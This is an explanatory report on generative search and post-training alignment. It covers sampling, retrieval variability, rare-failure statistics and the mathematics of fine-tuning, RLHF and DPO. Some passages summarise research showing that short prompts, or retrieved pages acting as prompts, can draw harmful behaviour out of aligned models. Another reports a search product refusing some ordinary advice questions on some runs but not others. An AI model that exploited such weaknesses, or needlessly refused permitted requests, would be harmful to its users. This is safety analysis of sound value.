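# Using post-training alignment to prevent harmful, biased or misleading answers from generative search

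## What is generative search, and what is post-training alignment?

Generative search is web search in which a language model writes the answer. A conventional search engine returns a list of existing web pages. A generative search system, such as Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot or the AI Overviews at the top of many Google result pages, returns "a written text and a handful of links" (*What Drives AI Citations?*, 2026). Post-training alignment is the training that developers give such a model after it has learned to produce text, to make the answers they want more likely and harmful, biased or misleading ones less likely.

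Most people who read these answers did not seek out an AI system. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users for AI Overviews alone. It also notes that Google puts the summaries in its ordinary search page, where many readers may not realise that a machine wrote them.

### One query, two searches

A classic search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query such as "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Google describes the stages in its *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works*. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and download the pages they find. Other software analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks the most representative page of each group and may store it in the index, a very large database. When the query arrives, Google's machines look up matching pages and rank them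 by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's language, location and device.

The searcher then sees a list of existing pages, such as a university's gardening advice, a herbicide maker's product page and a forum thread. The searcher opens a couple of them, notices that one is meant to sell a product, and decides which to believe.

The generative version starts from the same index. *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, Google's guide for site owners, uses the lawn query as an example. In that example, the model first turns the query into several related ones, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", a step Google calls query fan-out. Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for these queries. Text from the pages then goes into the model's input with the question and the operator's standing instructions, so the model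 receives one long document that ends where the answer should begin.

The model then writes the answer in a loop, which *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains without formulas. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. For example, after "Apply the herbicide in early", the model might put 60% on "spring", 25% on "autumn" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives (the figures are invented). Most systems sample, meaning they draw the next token at random according to these probabilities, because always taking the most probable one makes for dull, repetitive prose. If they draw "autumn",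 the rest of the answer has to follow on from that word, and the next person with the same query may read about spring. This is one reason operators find generated answers hard to control.

### Answering from memory, from documents, or by searching

A language model can also answer the lawn question without any documents. It then relies on patterns learned from its training text, which ends at some date. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Such an answer doesn't link to any page that a reader could check.

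Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents for a query and adding them to the model's input before it writes. Google's *AI Overviews*, a company blog post from May 2024, emphasizes that the summaries differ from ordinary chatbots' answers because they draw on Google's web ranking as well as what the model learned in training. Basic RAG retrieves documents only once, so if those pages are poor, the model still writes from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists this among the method's weaknesses, along with the lack of any way to refine the query.

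A search agent is a language model that decides for itself whether to search, writes its own queries and may search several times. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model writes reasoning about what information is still missing, then a query, and a retriever adds passages to the input. The cycle repeats until the model judges that it has enough information and writes the answer. In the lawn example, an agent might find that the right treatment depends on the type of grass and run a second search on that. The number of queries varies a good deal between products. In the conversations that *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examines, the median per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, with maximums well above ten. Claude sent its queries one after another, while ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent theirs in parallel batches.

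The distinction matters for safety because each arrangement lets different text into the answer, but it is less clear in practice. Copilot, for instance, determines for each prompt whether to fetch web pages. Even when a model retrieves documents, it can still draw on its training, so a sentence with a link beside it may come from the linked page, from training, or from both. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. This finding identifies the source of the links, but not necessarily of the sentences beside them.

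### What the reader stops doing

In the classic search, the person with the weedy lawn saw who had written each page, compared the pages and discounted the sales pitch. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, argue that once a model stands between the reader and the retrieved pages, the model does this work instead. The reader no longer inspects the documents or weighs their relevance, trustworthiness and context.

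Mitra and colleagues compare a model's summary of its sources to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time a player whispers it to the next. The summary can differ from its sources in ways that are hard to spot. Even a sentence copied word for word can mislead without the paragraph around it. They expect the distortion to be worse when a model answers from its training data, because there is then no source text to keep the answer close to.

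Readers can check a generated answer by following its links, but Mitra and colleagues thought it unlikely that people would do so diligently, and later data support them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. About 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with an overview (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

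These figures are observational. Queries that trigger an overview differ from those that don't, and although the gap remained after statistical controls for this, the researchers rightly don't call it causal. They also had to re-run the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some pages may have changed in between. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) adds experimental evidence from a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, in which Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside sites. Xu and colleagues put the drop at 38%, with no gain in how satisfied users said they were.

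A reader who doesn't click a link may not have been misled, since someone who wants the boiling point of water has no need to open a page. Still, the low click rates are awkward for operators, because checking is the safeguard they recommend. In its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns that the feature "can and will make mistakes" and tells people to click the links and look in more than one place. Hardly anyone seems to click the links, so the model's errors tend to reach readers uncorrected. The quality of the generated text therefore matters more than the quality of any one page in a list of search results ever did.

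### Harmful, biased, misleading

*Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback* (Ai, Dou and Zhang, 2025), a survey chapter on generative information retrieval, puts all bad outputs under one heading, the prevention of harmful outputs. It helps to distinguish between the kinds.

A harmful answer gives instructions or advice that can cause injury. If the lawn answer suggested mixing bleach and vinegar to make a weedkiller, anyone who followed it could breathe in chlorine gas.

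A biased answer repeats a stereotype or treats groups of people unequally. Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot* (2026) gives an example from translation. A system that translates "He is a nurse" and "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, and then back into English may return "She is a nurse" and "He is a doctor".

A misleading answer is false, unsupported, or distorted by an omission. For example, if a page says that a herbicide is safe for pets once the grass has dried, an answer that says only that it is safe for pets is misleading. In this report, an answer is grounded if the cited or retrieved source supports it, and factually accurate if it is true. A faithful summary of an incorrect page is grounded but inaccurate.

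These kinds of answer overlap (the pet owner's dog may well get sick), but they need different remedies. A judge can often recognise a dangerous instruction from a single answer, and the system can decline to give it, which is called refusal. Refusal does little for the translation problem, because "He is a doctor" is unobjectionable on its own and the fault appears only when someone compares it with the original or looks for a pattern across many outputs. Catching misleading answers requires checking whether the source supports each claim and whether the source is accurate. Refusal helps with these answers only when the system can detect that its evidence is weak.

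The remedies can also work against each other, as when a stricter filter against harmful content adds bias. Microsoft notes that a filter that treats the word "gay" as a sign of harmful content can suppress legitimate material about gay people.

### Where an operator can intervene

Between the raw web and the finished paragraph about weeds there are seven places where the company that runs the system can act.

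- The training data. Developers can filter out harmful text before a model learns from it, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. A change here reaches users only with a newly trained model.
- The index. Microsoft, in a report on Bing under the European Union's disinformation code, mentions demoting a website or delisting it altogether. Google has spam detection and Google's SafeSearch filter, a setting that hides explicit results. Measures like these are document filtering: they remove or demote pages before any person, or any model, reads them.
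- The query. Copilot runs the user's prompt and the conversation so far through input classifiers, separate models that screen for harmful requests.
- The system instructions. Operators place a standing text in the model's input. In Copilot's case it can include a line telling the model not to provide content that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm.
- The model's own training. This is where post-training alignment belongs. For AI Mode, its conversational search feature, Google writes in Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that it rewards the model during training for statements that are likelier to be accurate and that have backing in the material supplied to it.
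- The finished answer. An output classifier, again a separate model, checks the text and can block it.
- The decision to show no generated answer. Google tries to keep AI Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and off "data voids", odd or rare queries on which the web holds little good material. When a query suggests that someone may be at risk of self-harm, AI Mode aims to fall back on links and existing search features. Google does not publish the criteria, as Xu and colleagues point out, so outsiders can only infer them by sending queries and watching what comes back.

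Classic search engines controlled harmful content mainly in the index. Ai and colleagues observe that spam detection and keyword filtering could remove it directly, because people had already written everything the engine could display. When a language model writes the answer, the answer can be harmful, biased or misleading even if the retrieved pages are not. Ai and colleagues describe post-training as the most popular way to address this in generative systems.

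### Pre-training and post-training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model is trained only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens taken mostly from the web. The resulting base model is a poor search assistant. Barolo explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to be continued, so it might follow a question about weeds with another question about weeds, as a forum page would. It also reproduces whatever its training text contained, including misinformation and abuse.

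Post-training starts from that base model and changes its behaviour in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict good responses to a set of instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early example, used roughly 13,000 such responses written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from people who compare answers, from a second model trained to imitate their judgments, or from an automatic check.

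Developers had practical reasons to align their models. Ai and colleagues describe how users tricked Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay into making misogynistic statements in 2016, and how Meta's BlenderBot 3 picked up racist ones soon after its release in 2022. They write that almost every large language model now goes through some alignment process before release.

Post-training differs from the other six points because it changes the model itself. An index filter changes what the model reads, and an output classifier only passes or blocks what the model has already written. System instructions influence the writing, but they are only part of the input, and retrieved pages may conflict with them. Post-training changes the probabilities behind every token, whatever the query or retrieved pages. The output is still probabilistic, so harmful answers remain possible. Microsoft combines safety fine-tuning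 with classifiers and a system message in Copilot, but it still describes the models as "probabilistic" and warns that its safeguards may occasionally let a harmful answer through.

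## Why is a generated answer harder to control than a list of documents?

Ai and colleagues describe how older engines screened pages in advance, then write that language models make control "significantly more difficult due to their stochastic nature", meaning the randomness in how the models produce text. Randomness explains only part of this difficulty, and probably the smaller part.

There are four separate reasons why a generated answer could be harder to control:

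- Nobody can list the possible answers in advance.
- Sampling makes the answers to one query vary.
- The answer depends on the exact wording of the query and on everything else in the model's input, including the retrieved pages.
- An answer can join harmless pieces of text into something harmful.

Of the four problems, only sampling involves chance. An operator can turn sampling off by setting the software to always choose the most probable token, but the other three problems would remain.

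### How document filtering works

Suppose a web page recommends pouring petrol on a lawn to kill the weeds. A conventional search engine can deal with it as follows.

1. A crawler downloads the page, so the engine now holds a fixed text with a known address.
2. Before anyone searches, software examines that text. Spam detection looks for signs that the page exists to manipulate rankings, and a keyword filter looks for listed words.
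3. If the page fails, the engine drops it from the index or ranks it so low that few people will ever see it.

A search engine can only show pages from its index, so one decision about the petrol page applies to every later user, however they phrase the question. The index is enormous but finite, and someone could in principle read any page in it before a searcher does.

Document filtering has weaknesses too. Spammers rewrite their pages to get past it, and publishers can repost deleted text at a new address. The web is also too big for people to review, so software makes nearly all the decisions. It removes some good pages and misses some bad ones.

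Some pages are harmful only in certain contexts, so neither keeping nor removing them is right in every case. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match, Grossman, Smith and colleagues searched Google for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", and the AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). The overview cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim. A filter had no good reason to remove the post. In a list of results, readers could have seen who posted it and perhaps recognised the joke. The overview restated the claim as fact, so its answer was false even though it was grounded in a source.

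Lists of results also vary. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment and compared the sources by rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) that gives most weight to the top of the list. Ordinary Google results scored 0.86, AI Overviews 0.69 and Gemini 0.52. This variation does little harm to document filtering, because both lists come from the same index and removing the petrol page from it removes the page from both.

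### Nobody can list the answers

A language model has no index of answers. It has a probability for each next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of those. Write x for the input (the operator's instructions, the query and the retrieved pages) and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the answer. Then:

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer that begins "Apply the herbicide" is the chance that "Apply" comes first, times the chance that "the" follows "Apply", and so on to the end. Post-training changes these chances, but it can't delete an answer, because the answer isn't stored anywhere. Even if developers make one harmful sentence very unlikely, the training may not carry over to every other sentence with the same meaning.

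With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token answer can take 100,000²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would be 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible answers.

Switching off sampling helps, because each exact input then has a single answer. For very common queries, an operator could store that answer, check it and serve it to everyone, which would bring back something like an index. This wouldn't work for other queries, because users can type anything and the retrieved pages keep changing. *What Drives AI Citations?* measured how quickly they change by comparing how often engines cited different pages of the same website. Within a two-week window, 63–67% of those differences were repeatable. Windows ten weeks apart had only 14% in common for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and nothing for Perplexity, so an answer may rest on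 different pages a few months after someone checks it.

### Small changes to the input, and harmless parts

Grossman and colleagues also made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. The overlap in AI Overviews' sources fell from 0.69 for two runs of an unchanged query to 0.49 for an edited one. For ordinary Google results it fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and for Gemini, which was already inconsistent, it hardly changed. When the sources changed more, the generated text did too (a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews), so a trivial edit to a query can change what the reader learns even without random sampling.

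A conventional engine is also sensitive to wording, but a new wording only changes which screened pages it returns, whereas a generative system can produce text that nobody has screened. Output classifiers check the finished text, but they are also sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows one whose safety score varies widely between equally harmless phrasings of a refusal.

A generated answer can combine harmless sources into harmful advice. In an invented example, one page correctly recommends permethrin for fleas on dogs, and another correctly explains how to apply flea drops to a cat's neck. Permethrin is poisonous to cats, so an answer that takes the product from the first page and the instructions from the second could kill the cat. A document filter would be right to pass both pages. Filtering what a model reads is still worthwhile, but it can't catch a mistake that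 the model introduces while writing. The source audits by Grossman and others don't measure how often such combinations happen, so it is hard to say how important this cause is compared with the others.

### How much sampling adds

Operators control sampling with a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores for the tokens by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At temperature 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and below 1 it favours the likelier tokens more strongly. If "spring" has a probability of 60% and "autumn" 25%, "spring" is 2.4 times as likely as "autumn" at temperature 1 and about 5.8 times as likely at 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

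In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how consistently models refuse the same harmful request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request 20 times per model, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 runs for 18–28% of the requests. With the temperature fixed at 1 and only the seed changing, the label changed for 12–24%.

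Most of this inconsistency concerned borderline requests. In one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, responses to 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Sampling made the models less predictable and therefore harder to test, but higher temperature didn't make them more harmful on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the text was less coherent.

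Even at temperature 0, the label changed for 5–12% of requests. The judge caused some of those changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model, and rounding probably caused the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a very slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that token can then differ. In a test that *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* recounts, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, which all matched for the first 102 tokens.

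*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects are negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. That fits Larsen's result, since a model given a borderline request has a decent chance of either refusing or complying. Reasoning models are affected most, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a small early difference can change the direction of a long chain of reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab shows that engineers can fix the order of the additions, though this slows the model somewhat, so operators can get identical answers to identical inputs.

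### Where the variation in search products comes from

Larsen's models had no search attached. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) tested services that do search. In July 2026, the researchers put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Every question called for a list, on topics including health and products. Two runs of the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. That could matter a good deal for a list of treatments, but the study compared the answers only with each other and didn't check whether they were right, so the 32% isn't an error rate. A service may switch between several good options or repeat the same wrong one.

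*Ask Again* does not establish why answers vary between runs, because outsiders see only the finished product. Retrieval, sampling and the companies' own experiments could all contribute. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) puts the overlap in cited websites between repeated runs at about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. But something other than the visible sources was also changing the answers. In the *Ask Again* data, even two ChatGPT answers with the same search query and the same cited sites had a rank-biased overlap of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for ChatGPT runs in general.

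*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) has the best evidence on the split, from a narrower product. Its auditors submitted 10,000 questions, three times each, to Reddit Answers, which writes its replies from Reddit posts. For questions from large communities, 89.6% of the pairs of answers that drew on identical posts were nearly identical in text. When the posts differed, that happened in one pair out of 8,657. Almost all of the variation came from retrieval, so turning the temperature down would have changed very little. (A cache of stored answers would produce a similar pattern, but the auditors state that the system answers each submission afresh.)

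They also conclude that refusals are "mostly deterministic", because all three runs agreed on whether to refuse for 99.5% of the questions. But Reddit Answers refused only about 1% of the questions in any run, so agreement was bound to be high. It refused about 50 questions on some runs and answered them on others, and the refusal rates imply that it refused only 70 to 90 all three times. More than a third of the questions that it refused at least once were therefore answered on another run. These were mostly ordinary requests for advice, so the result is limited evidence about dangerous ones.

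Reddit Answers and ChatGPT may use different settings, and results from one corpus of forum posts may not hold for the web as a whole. Still, retrieval looks like a large source of variation wherever researchers have been able to examine it, and an operator can't remove that variation by changing the temperature.

### Rare failures at scale

An operator can't check every generated answer beforehand and has to rely on testing a sample. This works badly for rare failures, which add up over many answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of answers times the failure rate. A system that fails once in 100,000 answers will therefore produce about 10,000 failures in a billion answers. Each failure can be a different text shown to a different reader, so there may be no shared page for the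 operator to take down.

Showing that a generative search system has a very low failure rate takes many tests. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs that chance to be below 5%, which for small p requires about 3/p tests. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 300,000 tests with no failures.

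A small test would usually miss rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) directly counted 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one model. At that rate, a batch of 512 runs has a 96% chance of showing no failures. Even the full count is imprecise, since 8 failures are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 16 in 100,000.

Repeating a query can make users more likely to see at least one harmful answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing one and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With sampling off and the same pages retrieved, one person repeating a query gets the same answer each time, apart from differences caused by rounding. But a hundred people who each phrase it slightly differently may still get a hundred different answers.

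Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much results can differ between one attempt and many. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained models, once each with greedy decoding, then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, sampling off | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
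|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the requests, even if every answer were safe. But the same judge flagged something for only 18% of Olmo's requests, so its false alarm rate there can't be much above 2 in 100,000. If the rate is similar for the other models, false alarms explain only a modest part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. These are small models without search, though, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to a commercial product.

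Switching sampling off does not solve the problem in this table. The left column is much lower, but it covers only one wording of each request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A greedy test of 313 sentences is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to other sentences.

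Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures without running all the tests. Safety evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models receive billions. So the researchers estimated, for each test query, the probability that an answer would show the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every answer so far has been a refusal. For a set of different queries with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is:

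1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to fail, but the few worst queries often account for much of it. In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one indicates what the top 0.1% looks like. With 100,000 queries, the worst will come from the top 0.001%, which the test probably didn't sample. Jones and colleagues found that if the highest failure probabilities are transformed to −log(−log p) and plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, they fall roughly on a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten worst test queries and extended it.

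When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests. That margin is wide, but the estimate is more useful than a test result of zero. The bigger limitation is that they never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, which is well short of what is needed to reach a billion queries. They also assumed that real queries resemble the test queries. That assumption is hard to rely on in search, because people ask about events from the same day, and some adapt their queries to get round refusals.

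### What the theorems prove

Ai and colleagues cite *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) for their remark about the stochastic nature of language models, but the paper's main theoretical result doesn't depend on sampling. Under the paper's assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it altogether, the model isn't safe from someone who can choose the prompt.

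They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt, and alignment makes α small. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A prompt changes the weights as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses, so text more typical of the bad part makes the model continue more like that part. The number β measures how strongly one such sentence distinguishes the two parts, and each one multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by roughly e^β.

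Odds that multiply grow quickly, and this is what drives the theorem. Let γ be a negative score that the bad part never rises above on average, whatever the prompt. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, all plausible given the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, the formula gives 2.4, so a three-sentence prompt is enough. Making the bad part another thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because the prompt has shifted the entire distribution and the most probable token now also comes from the bad part.

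The proof needs some strong assumptions. The model has to split into two such parts, which must stay distinguishable however long the text gets. The bad part has to behave badly under every prompt. Each sentence must have a true score, although in practice people disagree about what counts as harmful. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model writes. Nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 trained to behave badly. The aligned model began to behave badly after a few sentences, about as the theory predicted. But the experiments tested agreeableness and anti-immigration views, which are quite different from dangerous instructions.

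The same experiments suggested that alignment training might lower α while raising β, which would make the bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. Wolf and colleagues leave that as a conjecture. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) focuses on training and examines the most that any alignment algorithm can achieve with a given starting model and reward. That limit assumes an ideal reward, which developers don't have.

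For a search operator, the theorem is a reason not to treat a low failure rate as security against determined attackers. Retrieved pages are part of the prompt in a search system, so the text that shifts the model needn't come from the user. The theorem can't be used to predict how often ordinary searchers will meet a harmful answer, because it shows only that a bad prompt exists, not how many people will enter it. It also covers only the model, not the classifiers that operators put around it, and Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. The theorem would not apply to a behaviour that training had removed completely, but an operator could never confirm this by testing, because no number of clean tests can show that a probability is exactly zero.

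## How does post-training change what a model says?

Post-training makes bad answers less common but does not eliminate them. This follows from the mathematics of the training. Post-training methods differ mainly in how they distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts paired with good responses. In the lawn example, the prompt would be the question together with the retrieved pages. The response would recommend a suitable herbicide, keep the warning about pets and cite the right page. Training makes that response more probable by minimising a loss, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on these methods, give as the average over all examples of:

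loss = −log P(good response | prompt)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token adds its own term to the loss. If the next token in the response is "spring" and the model gives it a probability of 60%, that token adds −log 0.6, or 0.51. Once training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds 0.11.

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write responses and compare the model's outputs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A stronger model can also write the responses, an approach OpenAI used for search. Its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search* (October 2024), describes the search model as a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned partly on synthetic data, including outputs of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A model trained this way can pick up the other model's mistakes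 as well as its good behavior.

The method works well for faults that a good example can correct, such as missing citations, poor formatting or a clumsily worded refusal. It is weaker against dangerous answers because the training data contains no examples labelled as dangerous. Raising the probability of the good response lowers the total probability of all the others, but nothing in the loss function makes the bleach-and-vinegar recipe's probability fall further than that of a dull but harmless answer.

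### A reward model from people's choices

Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a perfect one, and Zeng and colleagues note that such choices usually cost less to collect. The rejected answers also provide the bad examples that supervised fine-tuning lacks. Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors rank the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number.

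The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If A's reward is 1 point higher, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is 4 points higher, about 98%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

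The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A comparison between two dangerous answers therefore still produces a winner, and the formula cannot record that both were unacceptable. It also assumes a single scale of quality with some random noise, so it averages over raters who disagree on principle.

Reward models are well suited to catching faults that people notice when reading an answer, such as insults, rambling or ignoring the question. They are less reliable at catching false claims that sound right, because a rater who doesn't know the subject may well approve of them.

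### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

The reward model then scores answers that the language model writes during training. This stage needs only prompts, of which InstructGPT used about 31,000. Write P_old for the model's probabilities before this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning, and P_new for those after it. Training tries to maximise:

expected reward − β × KL(P_new ‖ P_old)

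The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. For one prompt, it is the average of log(P_new/P_old) over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The positive number β controls how heavily the divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones.

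*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may keep giving the same high-scoring answer.

The problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y:

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

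Suppose a model answers a prompt with a bad answer with probability 0.02 and a good one with probability 0.98, and the bad answer scores 4 points lower. With β at 1, the bad answer's weight becomes 0.02 × e⁻⁴ and the good answer's stays at 0.98. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the bad answer a probability of about 0.00037. With β at 0.5, the factor e⁻⁴ becomes e⁻⁸, and the probability falls to about 0.000007. In a billion answers to that prompt, the bad one would still appear about 370,000 times in the first case and 6,800 times in the second.

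The probability never reaches zero, because exp(reward/β) is positive for any finite reward. Training reweights the answers and deletes none of them.

A small β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, which is a reason not to make β very small. The table includes a case in which the reward model wrongly scores the bad answer 1 point above the good one.

| β | Probability of the bad answer, if scored 4 points lower | Probability of the bad answer, if wrongly scored 1 point higher |
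|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.00037 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.000007 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.000000002 | 0.53 |

At a β of 0.25, the model almost never gives the bad answer that was scored correctly, but the wrongly scored one has become the more likely of the two. The right β therefore depends on how much developers can trust the reward.

In practice, training only approximates this solution, because computing Z would mean scoring every possible answer. Instead, the model writes some answers, and the training software makes the better ones more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of several algorithms that Zeng and colleagues describe, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers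 get rewards of 3, 3, 3 and −1, the average is 2, so the first three end up with about +0.6 each and the last with −1.7. The update then raises the probability of the first three and lowers that of the last, with a limit on the size of each step.

The software can directly lower the probability of a bad answer only when that answer appears in the group. An answer with a probability of 0.02 appears in about 15% of groups of eight, and one with a probability of 0.00037 appears in about 0.3%. This is one reason developers look for prompts that provoke bad answers. The formula also reweights answers separately for each prompt, so when users type prompts that were not used in training, the result depends on how well the model generalises.

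Post-training reduced some kinds of bad output in InstructGPT more than others. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It was not significantly better on two tests of social bias. InstructGPT is an old model without search, but the first set of tasks is close to what a generative search system does with retrieved pages.

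### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the two sets of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(P_new(y | x)/P_old(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

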